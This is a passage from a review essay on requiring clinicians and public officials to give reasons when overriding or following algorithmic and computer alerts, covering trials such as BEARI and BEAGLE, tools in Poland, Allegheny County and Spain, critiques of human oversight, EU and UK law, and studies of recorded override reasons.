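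The researchers randomly assigned each practice to have or not have each of the three interventions. This factorial design produced eight combinations, from no intervention to all three. Every clinician, including those in the control practices, received education about the guidelines. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for diagnoses that did not warrant them. The researchers adjusted each intervention's effect for the others that a practice was using.

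| | Rate at start | Rate at month 18 | Fall beyond that in control practices, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |

Antibiotic prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in practices with the justification prompt and by 11 points in control practices. The 7-point difference amounts to about one fewer antibiotic prescription for every 14 visits. The education and the clinicians' knowledge that they were in a study may have contributed to the fall in control practices. A health system that introduced the prompt without a control group could easily have credited it with the full 18-point fall.

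The clinicians were volunteers, and either they or their clinics received about $1,200 per full-time participant. Clinicians who did not want to take part might have responded less to the prompt.

A clinician could also avoid the alert by recording a different diagnosis for which antibiotics are appropriate. The visit would not be included in the main count, so the measured prescribing rate would fall without any change in treatment. The protocol lists antibiotic prescribing more broadly as a planned secondary outcome, which could help detect this.

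#### Whether accountability made the difference

The suggested alternatives intervention had no social element and was the only one of the three without a statistically significant effect. The other two may have worked because clinicians cared what their colleagues would think.

The results give only limited support for this. The estimated effect of suggested alternatives was almost as large as that of peer comparison, and its interval barely includes zero. But a test comparing the prescribing trend with that in control practices showed no sign of an effect (p = .66). The estimates for justification and suggested alternatives differ by two points and their intervals largely overlap, so the trial does not show that either worked better.

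Even a clear difference would not show that accountability was the cause, because the justification prompt also displayed the guideline and added work. The peer comparison emails added no step to an order, yet prescribing fell, so social pressure can apparently change prescribing without making it more laborious. It is unclear whether the justification prompt also worked through social pressure. Researchers could test this by having some clinicians type reasons that colleagues can see and others type reasons that stay private.

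The alert itself may account for some of the effect. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing after computer alerts or prompts were introduced. But *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children's medicine, found that interventions that included accountability and feedback on performance reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. Because that finding groups accountability with feedback, it provides little evidence about the value of a typed reason.

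### Twelve months without the prompts

After 18 months, the researchers removed all three interventions and followed prescribing for another year. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates, though its starting estimates differ slightly from those at the end of the trial.

| | Rate at removal | Rate 12 months later | Gap below control at removal, in points | Gap 12 months later, in points |
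|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 | 3.0 |

Within a year, the gap between the justification practices and the control practices shrank by four-fifths and was no longer significant. Practices that had used peer comparison still prescribed significantly less than control practices.

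If typing reasons had changed how clinicians thought about these infections, more of the effect should have lasted. The reversal suggests that the prompt worked mostly at the moment of ordering, through the reminder, the audience or the extra step. This fits the researchers' view that the clinicians already knew the guidelines, in which case they had little to learn from explaining why they were prescribing an antibiotic for a cold.

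According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, the researchers thought the effect of peer comparison may have lasted longer because it never depended on prompts in the record. Clinicians may also have come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. This second explanation is plausible, because an email giving a clinician's overall rate describes how they practise, whereas a prompt concerns only one order, but the trial did not test it.

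The researchers recommend that institutions consider using such interventions long term. For a justification prompt, that means clinicians would go on typing reasons indefinitely.

### The trial with older patients

A later trial, BEAGLE, tested similar prompts on three kinds of unnecessary care. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomly assigned 60 practices with 371 clinicians to receive either education alone or education and alerts. The alerts ran for 18 months from September 2020 and concerned:

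- PSA tests, which are blood tests used in screening for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or over;
- urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over;
- diabetes treatment that lowers blood sugar too far in patients aged 75 or over.

All the alerts described possible harms or what other doctors do. The alerts for PSA and urine tests, but not the diabetes alert, also asked clinicians who went ahead to give a reason, which appeared in the patient's record under the heading "Testing Justification". If a clinician entered nothing, the record showed "No justification given".

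| | Reason requested | Rate per 100 patients with alerts, before and after | Rate per 100 patients with education only, before and after | Adjusted difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests | Yes | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine tests without a recorded reason | Yes | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Diabetes overtreatment | No | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

The effect was much larger where clinicians had to give a reason. That requirement may explain the difference, but the three decisions are also very different. Leaving out a test takes no effort, while reducing a diabetes drug means changing a treatment that the patient is used to and may want to keep.

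The PSA result also depends heavily on the control group. After adjustment, testing fell by 0.4 per 100 men in the practices with alerts and rose by 8.2 per 100 in the others. On these figures, the prompt prevented an increase more than it cut existing testing. Because of what Persell and colleagues call a minor error in the randomisation, the groups also started far apart, with average rates of 30.9 per 100 men in the clinics that would get alerts and 18.7 in the rest. Unusually high rates tend to fall over time and unusually low ones to rise, which could exaggerate the benefit. The analysis adjusted for starting rates, which should remove at least part of this problem.

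The improvement in urine testing may partly reflect a change in how clinicians recorded symptoms. A test counted as unnecessary if the record contained no diagnostic code for a relevant symptom or other reason, so clinicians could improve the figures by recording symptoms more carefully without ordering fewer tests, as Persell and colleagues acknowledge. However, they also found that urinalyses among all women in the age group fell slightly, by about 1 per 100, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

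BEAGLE had no group that received plain alerts, so it can't show what asking for a reason added. Persell and colleagues compare it with a trial by Ho and colleagues, which used similar interruptions for five recommendations, including one on PSA tests. Those alerts stated the recommendation without describing harms or asking for a reason, and overuse did not fall significantly. But a simple recommendation against PSA testing reduced testing in a non-randomised study of a healthcare system for veterans in Los Angeles, so it is unclear whether a plain alert would have worked as well in BEAGLE.

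BEAGLE's alerts ended with the trial, and the results a year later were mixed. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that the effect on urine tests lasted but the effect on PSA tests did not. In Northwestern University's *Reducing Unnecessary Care With Electronic Alerts*, Persell says that without the alerts doctors started screening more elderly men again. One possible reason is that doctors can keep recording symptoms out of habit without a prompt, but have to resist the temptation to order a test with each patient. If so, the lasting effect on urine tests is weaker evidence about patient care than the effect on PSA tests.

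### Trials on opioids

Two trials tested justification prompts for opioid prescribing. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (2022) covered 525 clinicians at 48 practices who were treating acute pain in patients not already taking opioids. It compared a justification prompt, monthly emails comparing clinicians with one another, both, and neither.

The paper's discussion leads with the findings for the emails, which were associated with lower odds of an opioid prescription at the first visit, of opioid treatment lasting more than three months, and of a patient taking opioids together with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. This adds to the evidence for telling clinicians how they compare with others, but not for asking them to type a reason.

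Opioid prescribing was already much lower than the researchers had expected when planning the trial. Each of the three health systems was running its own campaign against overprescribing, and clinicians also faced pressure from states and insurers. The prompt may therefore have added little accountability, as with the airline pilots.

The other trial, AESOPS-1, took place at clinics in Illinois and California. Veeva's *Application of Economics & Social Psychology to Improve Opioid Prescribing Safety* lists 555 participants. Clinicians in the intervention group saw different prompts depending on whether the patient was new to opioids, at risk of long-term use or already a long-term user. The prompts did not apply to patients with active cancer.

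AESOPS-1 combined the typed justification with other measures, including a commitment to address high-risk prescriptions and a tool for discussing more than the level of pain. The control clinics received only education. Comparing the two groups can therefore measure the effect of the whole package but cannot isolate the effect of the typed justification.

### Harm from an alert that was hard to override

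A stronger obstacle changes more decisions, including some that should have stood. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that researchers stopped early for this reason. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

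The usual practice was for a pharmacist to phone clinicians who had ordered the two drugs together. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to that practice or to an alert that blocked the order. The alert described the combination as completely prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it only by phoning the pharmacist or entering the one accepted reason, which was preventing a particular type of pneumonia. They entered that reason for seven of the 194 alerts.

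The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, 57% of responses were desirable with the block and 13.5% without it. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the block as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians reordered in about 43% of cases with the block, half the rate without it (86.5%).

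Four patients in the group with the block did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. A review of their records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial. The board had at first doubted whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the alert.

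For these patients, the warning against the combination was the wrong advice, and following it was overreliance. The trial's main measure could not show this because an abandoned order counted as a success even when the patient urgently needed the drug. The researchers found the four cases only because they checked every month for treatment delays. The alerts involved only 52 patients, so four is a substantial number.

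The cases don't prove that the block did more harm than good overall. Strom and Schinnar point out that proving this would require knowing how many patients came to harm from taking both drugs. The block was also much stricter than the prompt in BEARI, which let clinicians type any reason, or none, and continue at once. A field that accepts any explanation lets a doctor proceed when a patient is an exception the designer didn't foresee, which a list with one acceptable reason doesn't allow.

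Even with this block, the share of desirable responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. The trial lasted about six months, so it cannot show where the decline would have stopped.

The BEAGLE trial also measured harm. Women in the practices with alerts did not need more emergency or hospital care for urinary infections or sepsis. But among patients whose diabetes had been tightly controlled, an extra 0.47 per 100 went on to have very high blood sugar. This happened with the alert that did not ask for a reason, so a warning can carry this risk even when doctors can ignore it without explanation. Persell and colleagues note that the trial was too short to detect harm from fewer PSA tests, which might take many years to appear.

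### Following sound advice and catching bad advice

All these trials measured whether clinicians followed guidance that the researchers had good reason to think was sound, not whether clinicians could tell good advice from bad. In BEARI, an antibiotic for one of the listed diagnoses counted as inappropriate unless the record showed a condition that made an exception. Suppose that two in every 100 of these patients needed an antibiotic because of something the record did not show. If prescribing fell from 13 patients in 100 to 5, the measured result would be the same whether those five included both of the patients who needed the drug or neither of them.

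The prompts also pushed clinicians towards the computer's advice. That helps when the problem is a doctor's own habits, as with antibiotics for colds, but not when it is automation bias. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians did less of what they had to explain, so there is some reason to expect that asking for a reason only when users accept a recommendation would reduce acceptance. But the trial provides no evidence that users would become more selective about which recommendations they accept.

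A newer trial brings in a learned model. The protocol *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* combines justification prompts with machine-learning predictions of which patients have an elevated risk of overdose. For these patients, a prompt appears if a clinician does any of the following:

- starts an opioid for someone who has had none in the past year;
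- orders a dose above 50 morphine milligram equivalents, a unit for comparing the strength of opioids;
- prescribes an opioid and a benzodiazepine together.

The model's predictions determine which patients the prompts apply to, but the clinician has to justify a prescription, not a disagreement with the prediction. If the model wrongly rates a patient as high-risk, a clinician with good reason to prescribe must give that reason or change the order. If the model misses a patient who is at risk, no prompt appears, and the clinician may make an error of omission.

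A fall in risky prescriptions or overdoses would show that the combination is useful in practice. To show that the prompt helps clinicians notice the model's mistakes, researchers would also need to compare patients the model classified correctly with those it misclassified. That comparison requires a way to judge each patient's risk independently of the model.

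## Public agencies whose staff must give reasons for departing from an algorithm

Some public agencies require staff to give a reason when they change an algorithm's result. These one-sided prompts are part of everyday decisions on matters such as help for unemployed people and the safety of children. Unlike the clinical trials, the schemes had no control group, so their records can show how often staff departed from the algorithm, but not how often they would have done so without having to explain.

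### Job counsellors in Poland

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job offices used software from the labour ministry to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software filled in eight of the 24 answers in a questionnaire from existing records, and a counsellor interviewed each person and ticked the rest. The software then scored how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work.

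People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third, who supposedly had the worst prospects, could get very little. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type a justification. The ministry could check these changes, and an on-screen warning reminded counsellors that the system recorded each one. In its training materials, the ministry said counsellors could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers, which is a reason to doubt the unemployed person rather than the algorithm.

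The requirement seems to have come from the software and the ministry's handbook, not from the law. The Minister of Labour and Social Policy's 2014 regulation on profiling, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego*, lists the factors that determine a profile and the conditions under which an office may profile someone again. It contains no rule on overriding the computed result or giving a reason for doing so.

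Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, about one in 170, although 49.3% of counsellors changed at least one. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so at that rate a counsellor who profiled each of them once would change one or two profiles.

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, the written justification was one reason for the low rate, because it took time and exposed counsellors to checks by the ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In the decision rule for one-sided prompts, typing a justification adds to the effort of overriding and this fear adds to the loss from a mistaken override, so both raise the threshold for overriding.

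Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, so a reason that took a minute to type would have made the average interview almost a fifth longer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

#### Departures that left no record

Counsellors could also influence the result by choosing which answers to tick. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but none covered homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she suspected employers were rejecting them for having no address. The software recorded this as an ordinary answer, and she did not have to justify it.

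Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska later found, in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Some worked around it without openly correcting it. The 0.58% figure therefore covers only the departures that counsellors were willing to declare.

Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports on a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job offices, in which 44.6% of the offices thought profiling did not help them direct support better and 80.1% wanted changes to the rules. The most common complaint, made by 87.8%, was that the list of permitted help for each profile was unsuitable. This could have given counsellors a good reason to change a profile, but they rarely did.

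### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County in the US, child welfare staff use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites the county as an example of a place where overrides require a written justification and a supervisor's approval.

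When an override needs a supervisor's approval, the supervisor reads the reason before the override takes effect, whereas a Polish counsellor knew only that the ministry might check. A supervisor who knows the work could stop a mistaken override or help a colleague explain a sound doubt. But asking for approval takes more effort than typing a sentence, and staff may not raise doubts they expect a supervisor to reject.

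Green also cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which found that Allegheny staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. This finding is more informative than an override rate because it concerns whether staff disagreed in the right cases. It suggests that people can catch a tool's mistakes in an agency with such a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule helped, since staff might have caught as many errors, or more, without having to explain themselves.

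### Police and prison tools in Spain

Two Spanish tools provide more evidence on how often officials depart from an algorithm, but it is unclear whether their users must write a reason. How often they agree may therefore be unrelated to any justification prompt.

Police use VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer further abuse. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the system assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Higher levels lead to police patrols and tracking of the aggressor's movements, or even 24-hour surveillance, while lower levels lead mainly to follow-up calls.

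Officers using Viogén can raise its risk score if they believe the risk is higher. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure, as did Spanish officials in a New York Times article archived by the AI Incident Database. The rate may have been stable for a decade, or the later accounts may be repeating the 2014 figure.

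According to text on the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the risk less often when they felt overworked. This suggests that workload can reduce departures, though officers who report feeling overworked may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. It scores each inmate on 43 risk factors, according to Euronews (2024), and an audit found that it had directly affected the cases of about 7,713 people as of 2022. Justice professionals make the final decision on parole and can disagree with the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluations seem to match the tool's in the great majority of cases, but "great majority" is too vague to compare with the Polish or VioGén figures.

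### What a low departure rate can mean

A departure rate limits how many errors staff can have corrected, but it doesn't show what share of the errors they corrected. Suppose the Polish software had assigned the wrong profile to 10% of people. Of every 10,000 people, 1,000 would have had the wrong profile, and counsellors would have changed 58 profiles. Even if every change was right, they would have corrected fewer than 6% of the errors. If the software had been wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same 58 changes could have corrected all 50 errors.

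The table sets out the main explanations for a low rate and the further evidence that would support each one.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff avoid having to justify a departure | Departures rise in offices that stop asking for reasons |
| Staff are too busy to question results | Departures rise when they have fewer cases |
| Staff trust the tool | They say in anonymous surveys that its results are usually right |
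| The tool is accurate | Independent checks of accepted results find few errors |
| Staff adjust the answers instead of the result | A second interviewer enters different answers for the same people |

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shaped oversight in the Polish job offices. The requirement to type a reason is therefore unlikely to fully explain the 0.58% figure, and removing it might have changed little if interviews still lasted five minutes.

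Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found some of the profiling provisions unconstitutional in 2018, and parliament abolished profiling the following year. This removed both the requirement that counsellors explain overrides and the compulsory results they had been overriding, so there is no later override rate to compare with the earlier one.

In 2013, before the national launch, the ministry tried out the questionnaire in 24 job offices with almost 6,000 unemployed people. If it had required staff in a random half of those offices to give a reason for each override, it would have had at least a rough estimate of how much the requirement discouraged overrides.

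### Whether departures improve on the score

A decision to depart from an algorithm often determines whether anyone can later check that it was right. If a prison official keeps an inmate in prison despite a favourable score, nobody can learn whether that person would have reoffended if released, but if the official releases someone against the score and the person reoffends, the mistake is obvious. Records of outcomes therefore reveal more of the mistakes in lenient departures than in strict ones.

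Eticas cites a study of 410 prisoners on temporary release, in which 42.7% of those whom RisCanvi rated at high or medium risk of a violent offence did not reoffend. These ratings were not all errors, because a medium risk does not mean that someone will probably reoffend. The authorities had also chosen whom to release, so the released prisoners may have been safer than others with the same rating.

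VioGén has the opposite problem. When an officer raises a woman's risk level and she is not harmed again, the officer may have been too cautious, or the extra protection may have worked. The New York Times article reports that 14% of women whom the tool rated at low risk, and 8% of those at negligible risk, reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whose cases VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at low or negligible risk.

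Those cases show that the tool can miss serious danger, but they don't show how well officers would have done if they had departed from it more often. A comparison would need to cover women whose scores officers raised, women in similar circumstances whose scores they did not change, and the protection each group received.

The experiment in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these problems by using cases with known outcomes. Participants, including members of the public, students and professionals who work with RisCanvi, predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime. According to the 2022 version of the paper, they predicted more accurately with support from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi.

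This suggests that considering the score helps on average, but a professional might still be right to reject it in a few unusual cases.

Castillo Ocaranza, one of the researchers, says that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than they are. If so, professionals who depart from it will probably tend to be stricter, and outcomes rarely prove stricter departures wrong.

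Studies of American judges provide clearer evidence that people can depart from a score in harmful ways. Green reviews studies from several jurisdictions and reports that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Judges also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

Some of these overrides may reflect considerations that the score leaves out, since Green notes that pretrial tools do not cover everything a judge must weigh. A racial gap between people with the same score is harder to defend. The gap also shows why a low departure rate is not always bad. If staff mostly depart from a tool for poor reasons, an agency might benefit from asking them to explain, as with needless changes to sales forecasts.

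### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that staff could use their discretion, and seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume, without good evidence, that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong.

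His review of the research leads him to the opposite view. People follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. He also sees a basic difficulty in asking staff to judge the predictions of an algorithm that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

Green also concludes from this that oversight policies give a false sense of security. An agency can answer concerns about a faulty tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. He says an agency should improve or stop using a tool so unreliable that staff must often override it.

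Oversight also shifts blame onto staff who had little say in adopting the system. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks responsibility lay mainly with the people who chose to use the system.

He says little about rules that require reasons. He says researchers should evaluate staff training and written justification with supervisor approval, but he doubts that any such measure could fully remedy the flaws of oversight. His argument about blame, however, applies easily to a rule that requires reasons only for departures. An employee who departs from the tool leaves a signed explanation that others can criticise later, while one who accepts a bad result can say they followed the system.

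The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes a similar pressure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that staff may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system's recommendation later proves correct. A written reason could protect a careful employee in that situation, but only if the agency accepts that a well-founded decision can turn out badly.

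Some evidence suggests that Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. Students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues became much better at rejecting flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons, and staff in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. But the students also had to explain why they accepted suggestions, whereas agencies usually ask staff to explain only their departures.

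His argument about blame doesn't depend on that claim. He says that even reliable human oversight would reduce the pressure on agency leaders and vendors to answer for their choices. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it must explain in writing why the tool is suitable and give evidence that its form of human oversight works. The agency could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved the report.

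### What recorded reasons could add

The main reply to Green is that a written reason can be useful after the decision, even if writing it did not improve the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight of individual results from "systemic" oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. Reasons for overrides could help with systemic oversight. If 50 officials override a tool because it ignores recent changes in income, developers know what to investigate.

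The Polish ministry examined the reasons it collected. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite its 2014 report on why counsellors changed profiles. But the ministry had reasons for only 0.58% of results, which gave it a narrow view of the tool's faults. When counsellors used a standard answer to hide a homeless person's situation, the ministry had nothing to analyse.

The questionnaire remained as an optional aid after 2019, and the ministry then let counsellors type answers as well as choose them from the list. Flaszyńska writes that these changes followed proposals from 129 job offices and a meeting with 15 of them. The ministry thus changed the form after asking staff directly what was wrong with it, without relying on the few who had overridden a result.

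Recorded reasons could also support appeals, because a person challenging a decision needs to know why an official made it. In Poland, a prompt that asked for reasons only when staff departed from the algorithm would have produced an explanation for fewer than six in every 1,000 people. The rest would have had only a score, though an explanation would not have helped them appeal, since they had no right to do so. To support appeals, an agency would also need reasons for accepting the algorithm's recommendation, at least where the result harms the person concerned.

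### What the law requires

EU law puts more emphasis on people being able to override a system than on their explaining the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and disregard, override or reverse their output, but it does not require overseers to write down their reasons.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points to two other articles, Article 12 on record-keeping and Article 86 on the right to an explanation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, which is different from recording an official's reasoning. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to a meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system. A note made at the time of the decision would help the organisation explain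 it, but Article 86 doesn't require one.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation cannot escape these restrictions by adding a person who merely approves the results. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official guidelines requiring human oversight to be more than a "token gesture", but notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes it meaningful. A written reason might help show that a reviewer considered the case, though a rote reason would be poor evidence.

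In the UK, the ICO comes closer to asking for a justification, because it advises logging overrides with the reasons for them. But this is good-practice guidance and doesn't give every reviewer a legal duty to write one.

Green also cites 2020 ICO guidance that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person has just "rubber-stamped" it, and that very frequent agreement with a system may be a sign of this. Collecting reasons only for overrides could push reviewers towards agreement, which would make the log look more like evidence of rubber-stamping. Also recording reasons for a sample of acceptances would reduce that risk.

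## What people write when a reason is required

Recorded reasons can help an agency find faults in a tool or answer an appeal, but only if they are informative. Hospitals have large records of the reasons clinicians enter when they override warnings about risky orders, such as orders for two drugs that interact. Clinicians have to give a reason only when they override a warning, not when they follow it, and the warnings in the studies below come from fixed rules, not AI models.

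### How to judge a reason

A good reason is true, specific to the case and relevant to the error, and it gives a reader enough information to assess the decision. In the invented water-damage claim, the system recommended refusal because of old stains, but the plumber's report contradicted it. The table shows what a reviewer might write when overriding that recommendation.

| Reason for the override | What is wrong with it |
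|---|---|
| "I disagree with the system." | It would fit any claim. |
| "The photos show no stains." | It is false. |
| "The homeowner has always paid on time." | It has no bearing on what caused the damage. |
| "See plumber's report." | The reader still has to find out what the report contains. |
| "Plumber dates the split pipe to the night before, so the exclusion for gradual leaks doesn't apply." | Nothing |

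A reader can usually tell from the text alone whether a reason is specific, but needs the file to check whether it is true, and needs to know what the system got wrong to check whether it is relevant.

Most hospital studies focus instead on whether the override was the right decision. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The most common reasons were that the clinician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

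Across studies, reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, and 0% to 95% for alerts about drug interactions. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, so these ranges probably reflect differences between hospitals, their alerts and the criteria each study used. The figures are a poor measure of the quality of the reasons, because a clinician can type nonsense when correctly overriding an alert or give a plausible reason for a dangerous order.

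### Reasons without information

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 31 months of records from two hospitals in Riyadh. Clinicians overrode 4.23 million of 4.45 million alerts, or 95.2%. For each override, they had to choose an option from a list and could then type a reason when prompted.

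| Recorded reason | Number | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Other listed options | 228,032 | 5.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The list of options explains much of this. None of them mentioned anything about the patient. Most recorded only that a doctor or pharmacist had approved, reviewed or considered the order, which adds little to the override itself. One option let clinicians meet the requirement by recording that they had selected no reason.

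Some of the reasons clinicians chose can't have matched the alert. They chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts, so they must have chosen it at least 19,500 times for another type of alert. Some may have loosely counted a duplicate prescription as an interaction.

Clinicians could only give a specific reason by typing one, and they rarely did. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 9,158 (68%) were meaningless, such as "S" or "Gjgfh". Alsaidan and colleagues report 4,376 remaining entries, 73 too many, but the error hardly affects the percentages. Some of the meaningful entries only appealed to authority, such as "allowed by doctor". Others were informative, including one explaining that a patient was struggling with refills due at different times.

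Although the reasons were poor, two pharmacists who checked 307 overrides against patients' records judged 244 (79.5%) appropriate. That percentage can't be applied to all 4.23 million, because the sample included similar numbers of most alert types, while duplicate prescriptions accounted for about 80% of the alerts. The pharmacists judged 32 of 37 overrides of duplicate alerts appropriate, but only 16 of 37 overrides of "new drug allergy" alerts. A supervisor could not tell from the entry "physician approved override" whether an override was harmless or exposed a patient to an allergic reaction.

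Requiring people to type a reason doesn't ensure that they give a useful one. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined whether reasons entered at six US veterans' medical centres helped the pharmacists who checked the orders. Prescribers had to type a reason when they overrode a critical alert, but they gave none for 53% of these overrides. Of the reasons given, 43% were useful to pharmacists, so only about one critical override in five came with a useful reason.

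### Reasons that turn out to be untrue

Clinicians can give a clear and medically sound reason that doesn't match what they do. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. To override an alert, clinicians had to choose a coded reason, or choose "other" and explain in free text.

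The researchers reviewed 496 overrides and judged 158 of them (31.9%) inappropriate. They studied the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the figure may not be typical. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but added an explanation only 18 times (3.6% of all overrides).

For the overrides they considered appropriate, Slight and colleagues then checked whether patients' records supported the reasons.

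| Reason selected | Overrides checked | Supported by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |

When clinicians said they would monitor a patient, the researchers checked whether they ordered the relevant test within a set time, such as three weeks for a patient on warfarin. Clinicians did not do so for almost two-thirds of these patients. Some may have meant to and forgotten, but a colleague who relied on the recorded reason would still have been misled.

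The test for tolerance was easier to meet. It required only that enough time had passed since the patient started the newer drug, which doesn't prove that the combination caused no harm. But the paper's abstract implies that nothing in the records confirmed tolerance in any of the 78 cases.

People often give reasons that promise future action. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times. In 661 of those cases (89%), they selected a reason that began with "will", such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" or "will review chart".

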